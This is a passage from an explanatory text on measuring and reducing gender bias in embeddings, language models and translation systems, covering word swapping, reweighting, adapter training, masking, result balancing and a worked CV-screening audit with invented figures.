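A classifier could still recover the original gender bias of 88.9% of the most gendered words on Wikipedia. One reason is that gender-neutral words can carry a stereotype. "The nurse was gentle and the engineer was brilliant" contains no gendered words to swap, so the gender-swapped copy repeats it unchanged. Some of the remaining associations are also harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "engineer" and "car" may be associated for reasons unrelated to men.

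### When swaps go wrong

Automatically swapping gendered words can produce false statements. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of "she has hot flashes because of menopause", which becomes a sentence about a man. *FairFlow* (2024) adds that dictionary-based programs ignore context and miss any gendered word that isn't in the dictionary.

The list of word pairs can itself contain a stereotype. An early list paired "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although people now use it for women too. Words such as "breastfeed" have no sensible counterpart, and a list of male and female pairs leaves out non-binary people.

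Languages with more grammatical gender need more changes per sentence. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that a program has to find and update every word that refers to the same person. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that compiling the pairs can be expensive and that a mirrored copy roughly doubles the training data.

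Language models can now choose replacements that fit the sentence. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline that does this, then uses a model to check whether the new sentence is still factually and grammatically correct. But its instructions on plural nouns recommend replacing "Christians" in "The Christians gathered for worship" with the singular "Buddhist", so people should still read a sample of the output.

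### Removing, reweighting and adding documents

A team can also change which documents the corpus contains. Removing the articles that contribute most to a skew can shrink or even reverse it, as the *New York Times* experiment described earlier showed. But some of those articles were accurate obituaries of male astronomers, and a product might need their information about astronomy. The ranking of articles by their contribution also depends on one test's word lists, so the team should check the new embedding with other words.

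Reweighting keeps every document but makes some count for more. Suppose a corpus has 800 biographies of men and 200 of women. Giving each woman's biography a weight of 4 makes the totals equal. GloVe can do this by multiplying the co-occurrence counts from those biographies by 4. But the 200 biographies still describe only 200 women, and any odd phrase in one of them now counts four times as much.

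Adding 600 new biographies of women would provide more variety, though someone has to find them and get permission to use them. The new texts would not help much if they described women mainly as wives and mothers. For a dialect that the corpus barely covers, adding texts may be the only option, because weighting cannot supply words that never occur.

### Adding context to the input

Companies that buy access to a text embedding model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the text they send. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* tested this on 19 models. It took sentences such as "This person's profession is nurse" and added that the person was a woman, a man or of unknown gender.

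The test used 18 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male occupations. For each one, it checked whether the sentence was closer to female words, such as "aunt", or male words, such as "uncle". In the nine most biased models, 94% to 100% of occupations matched the stereotype. If the added sentence had removed the bias, about half would have matched.

No model came close to that. In some, most occupations still matched the stereotype, while in others nearly all ended up closer to the female words, which the paper calls over-compensation. In seven models, all 48 occupations ended up closer to the female words. But before the sentence was added, four of those seven had matched the stereotype for only 38% of occupations, the figure expected if all 48 were already closer to the female words (18 / 48 = 0.375). The added sentence may have changed very little in those four.

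The paper suggests a more promising use of context for search. The program first searches with a version of the query about a woman and keeps a fixed number of results. It then searches with a version about a man and keeps results until they include everything from the first search. In a small demonstration, this returned all 15 relevant passages and no irrelevant ones, while a fixed list of ten missed at least five. The user gets a longer list, and the developer has to know in advance which groups to name.

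### Training BERT on swapped sentences

A team with access to a model's weights can train it further on balanced text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, did this with three versions of BERT. They collected news sentences that contained a gendered pronoun or name and one of 60 occupations, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained the models further to fill in blanked-out words in these sentences.

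Their bias score compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, it averages log₂(P(he) / P(she)) over 51 sentences. It then averages the absolute values over the occupations. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as probable as the other.

| Words compared | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
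|---|---|---|---|---|
| he–she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| his–her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.47 |
| Male and female names | 1.37 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

BERT-base initially gave the more likely pronoun about 2.4 times the probability of the other, and 1.06 times afterwards. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews barely changed, from 92.3% to 92.4%. However, the training sentences used the same 60 occupations as the bias score, so the results don't show whether the method works for other occupations. Classifying film reviews is also a narrow test of the model's ability.

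The swapped text contained some strange sentences. In one, a president's remark about Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, became one about "Cynthia Geithner" that ended "You should give this feminine some tips". The procedure also didn't suit two other model families, RoBERTa and ALBERT, whose vocabularies split some of the occupation names into pieces.

### Weakening stereotypes in a large language model

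Swapped sentences teach a model about particular wordings, whereas the *Acmite* method (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) targets the idea behind many wordings, such as "women lack technical ability". The researchers used another language model to extract 3,953 gender stereotypes from existing datasets and write a fair alternative to each, for example that technical ability varies between individuals.

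The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If reading a stereotype changes what the model writes next, the mutual information between the stereotype and the answer is above zero. Training goes as follows:

1. The model predicts each word of a neutral answer three times: with the task alone, with a stereotype added, and with the fair alternative added.
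2. One part of the training objective rewards the model for giving the neutral answer a high probability when it sees only the task.
3. Another part penalises any difference between the predictions with and without the stereotype.
4. A third part penalises any difference between the predictions with the stereotype and with the fair alternative. This matters because the model's ordinary prediction may already be biased.

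The penalties use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.5 each, but 0.8 and 0.2 when its input includes a stereotype. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19. It would be zero if the stereotype did not change the probabilities.

Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter switches on when the cosine similarity between the user's text and any stored stereotype is at least 0.60. Otherwise, the original model produces the output.

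Lan and colleagues used three bias tests. BBQ consists of questions about a text that may not contain the answer. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. The last column averages scores for science questions, school mathematics and everyday physical reasoning.

| Model | BBQ, unclear cases (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | Average ability |
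|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | −1.59 → −0.46 | 59.06 → 55.63 | 67.45 → 64.39 | 73.10 → 73.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.14 → 0.00 | 57.50 → 56.25 | 67.54 → 67.02 | 68.21 → 68.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.55 → 0.71 | 63.44 → 59.38 | 70.68 → 68.06 | 75.54 → 74.29 |

Bias fell on every test, but often only slightly, and all three models still preferred stereotyped sentences. One test isn't enough, since before training Qwen3 was almost unbiased on BBQ but clearly biased on the other two.

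Llama's mathematics score fell from 84.15 to 80.94, a larger loss than the averages show. This is hard to explain, because the adapter switched on for under 1% of the mathematics questions in the Phi-4-mini tests, and the same rule should select roughly the same questions for Llama. That could account for a loss of about one point, not three. A team using Acmite should therefore test its own model's abilities. Leaving the adapter on all the time is worse, and reduced Phi-4-mini's mathematics score from 81.20 to 77.71.

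### Masking names and balancing results

An application can discard information before it reaches the embedding. For the film-review classifier described earlier, Packer and colleagues suggest replacing every name with the same placeholder. This takes little work, and "reviewed by" then gets the same score whichever name follows it.

Masking works less well when other details reveal the group. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed names and email addresses from résumés, then other words that predict gender, and studied how this affected the screening algorithm's performance. Removing a mention of a women's hockey club, for example, hides a clue to gender but may also remove evidence of leadership.

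The classifier itself can learn to ignore such clues. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict gender from the classifier's internal vectors, and the classifier learns to make this prediction harder while still doing its own task. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* found that one version of this method consistently improved fairness on full biographies. On biographies already stripped of explicit gender words, the benefit depended on the embedding model.

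Another option is to choose a different embedding, provided the team compares the alternatives in its own application. Packer and colleagues also suggest running several embeddings and handling cases where their results differ. For example, a recruiter could review those job applications by hand.

A search engine can correct its results after ranking them. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a method that balances the top results between documents associated with men and with women. In the GDELT Project's search for "ceo", three of the top four passages would be about men and one about a woman. A balanced list would replace the third passage about a man, which has a similarity of 0.661, with the second about a woman, at 0.645, a difference of only 0.016. But the method needs a gender label for each document, and someone has to decide whether an equal split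 is the right target.

The same paper has a useful rule for choosing how strongly to debias. Among the settings that lose at most 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, it picks the one with the least measured bias.

### Testing with paired inputs

Whatever a team changes, it can test the application with inputs that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a résumé test that changes only the applicant's full name. The test uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Men and women in the same racial group get the same surname, so the surname can't cause a difference in their results.

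Testing a version of each résumé with no name can reveal differences that comparing male and female names alone would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés with gendered names, whether male or female, below the nameless version, while others scored them above it. This matters if some applicants' names are masked and others' aren't.

### Which reply should a messaging app suggest?

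Packer and colleagues examine the interface question using the messaging app described earlier, whose imagined developer they call Tamera. The app may answer "Did the engineer finish the project?" with "Yes he did".

Tamera writes question templates, such as "Will the ___ be there today?", and fills them with 200 occupations. The bias score for each question uses the cosine similarity between the question and each reply:

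similarity of "Yes, she will" − similarity of "Yes, he will".

If the similarities were 0.58 and 0.61, for example, "plumber" would score −0.03 on this question. If it scored 0.01 on another, its total would be −0.02, a slight lean towards "he". The total grows with the number of templates, so occupations can be compared fairly only if they were all tested with the same templates.

The results include leans that Tamera accepts, such as "waitress" towards "she", and many that she doesn't. She has several choices:

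- **Accept the skew.** This costs nothing, and she at least knows what users may complain about.
- **Show both replies.** This takes up space on the screen, and it would look silly if the message were "Will she be there today?"
- **Retrain the embedding.** This could help her other products too, but she would have to check that the replies are still good.
- **Correct the ranking.** She could train the part of the app that chooses replies to ignore the skew.

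Packer and colleagues don't choose one of these options. Showing both replies seems best when the message gives no clue, because the right one depends on who the engineer is, which the user knows but no embedding can show. Suggesting "Yes, it's finished" would avoid the need to choose.

### Two translations instead of one

Google Translate has used the same idea since December 2018. Google replaced the single translation of the Turkish "o bir doktor" with two, "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". At launch, the feature covered sentences from Turkish into English, and single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Google's research blog.

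The first system produced the two translations separately. They often differed in more than gender, so it failed to show a pair for up to 40% of suitable requests. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, describes its replacement:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. If the translation has a gender that the original lacks, a second model rewrites it with the other gender.
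3. The system checks that the two versions differ only in gender, then shows both.

The second model was trained on millions of sentences with swapped pronouns, so the interface also depended on a technique for changing training data. Google measured how much less often the system chose a gender when the original didn't specify one. For Turkish, this reduction rose from 60% to 95%. When the system showed a pair, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

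In June 2026, Google's help page still listed the feature, which gave feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The translations appear in alphabetical order, which in English puts "feminine" first, so the order doesn't depend on which version the model assigns a higher probability. In February, Sheets (2026) announced in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* that Translate would suggest alternative phrasings and explain them, but didn't mention gender.

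Translation systems still often default to masculine forms in harder sentences. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, using sentences that mention two people. Where a stereotype could influence the choice, every system tested preferred masculine pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate used them four to six times as often as feminine ones. Further training on similar sentences raised a smaller open model's accuracy to 87.6%, compared with 22.8% for Google Translate, but slightly reduced the smaller model's general translation quality. The test counted "one" as the correct neutral pronoun, although few English speakers would write "One is helpful and kind". *ConGA* (2026) found that two newer systems based on language models still default to masculine forms when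 the gender is unclear.

### Choosing a remedy when the corpus mirrors real usage

If a corpus accurately reflects how people write, no faulty document explains the skew, and someone has to decide which associations are unwanted for a particular product. Each remedy gives that decision to different people:

| Remedy | Main cost | Who decides what is unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Swap words in the corpus | New training run, odd or false sentences | Whoever writes the word pairs |
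| Remove, reweight or add documents | New training run, lost or repeated content | Whoever selects the documents |
| Train the model further | Computing time, possible loss of ability | Whoever chooses the training examples |
| Mask names or other details | Loss of useful information | The application's developer |
| Balance the results | Slightly less relevant results, group labels | The developer or client |
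| Show both options | Space on the screen, extra effort for users | The user, within the options shown |
| Keep and document the association | Users may ignore the warnings | Whoever sets the permitted uses |

These decisions can be hard to see. In Acmite, a language model extracted the stereotypes and wrote the fair alternatives, so its output determined what the other models learned. The paper on context injection also notes that people may not recognise their own beliefs as biased. A team should therefore publish its word pairs or stereotypes and show them to members of the groups concerned before training.

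Correcting the application is usually better when the corpus reflects real usage. This preserves the record of how people write, and the team can measure whether the product treats people fairly. Changing the corpus makes more sense when many products will share the model and their developers are unlikely to test it.

Keeping the association is defensible when users want to study it, as in a historical archive, or when tests show that it doesn't affect the output. It isn't defensible in a tool that ranks job applicants if swapping a name changes who gets an interview. Documentation can stop someone from building such a tool unknowingly, but it doesn't make the tool fair. The documentation should state where the corpus came from, which period it covers, which groups and words the team tested, how much the scores varied, and which uses the team has ruled out. People may not read it, so a licence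 or access control can enforce the limits on use.

### A worked audit

Suppose a staffing agency wants to rank CVs for nursing and engineering vacancies with software that uses an embedding model the agency can't retrain. The figures in this example are invented.

Before looking at any vectors, the agency sets two standards. An applicant's gender should not affect whether they make the shortlist, and recruiters must find the shortlists as good as before.

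An analyst embeds 300 job titles, each in a short sentence, and loads the embeddings into the Embedding Projector. On the map, "nurse" is near "midwife" and "nanny". The list of nearest neighbours in the full space confirms this but doesn't show whether gender is the reason.

The analyst scores the job titles on ten gender axes, each built from a different pair of seed words. "Nurse" leans female on all ten, and "engineer" leans male on all of them. "Surgeon" leans female on some axes and male on others, so the analyst draws no conclusion about it.

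Analysts can compare the model with employment figures, which show that most nurses are women and most engineers are men. The model may simply reflect this, but the agency's standard still applies.

The agency tests the ranking with 400 real CVs, making a male and a female version of each by changing only the name and pronouns. It ranks both versions for one suitable vacancy, then counts the CVs for which only one version makes the shortlist, separately for nursing and engineering. Nursing has 60 such CVs, and the female version is shortlisted for 45 of them. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tests, so the agency concludes that the skew has reached the product.

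Recruiters don't need names to judge a CV, so the agency masks names and pronouns. This makes the two versions of each CV in the original test identical, so the analyst now varies clues that the masking leaves in place, such as a women's or men's sports club. Only 22 nursing CVs get different results, with 13 favouring women and 9 favouring men. Chance could easily produce that split, but 22 cases are too few to rule out a small preference, so the agency tests more CVs.

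To check quality, recruiters compare old and new shortlists without knowing which is which. If the new ones are worse, the masking has removed something useful, and the agency tries masking less or using a different embedding.

Filters may remove applicants with career breaks before the ranking, and recruiters who see names on the next screen may reintroduce the preference. The agency therefore sends the paired CVs through the whole system, including the recruiters' decisions, and compares who gets an interview. It repeats the test whenever the supplier updates the embedding model, since an update can change every vector.
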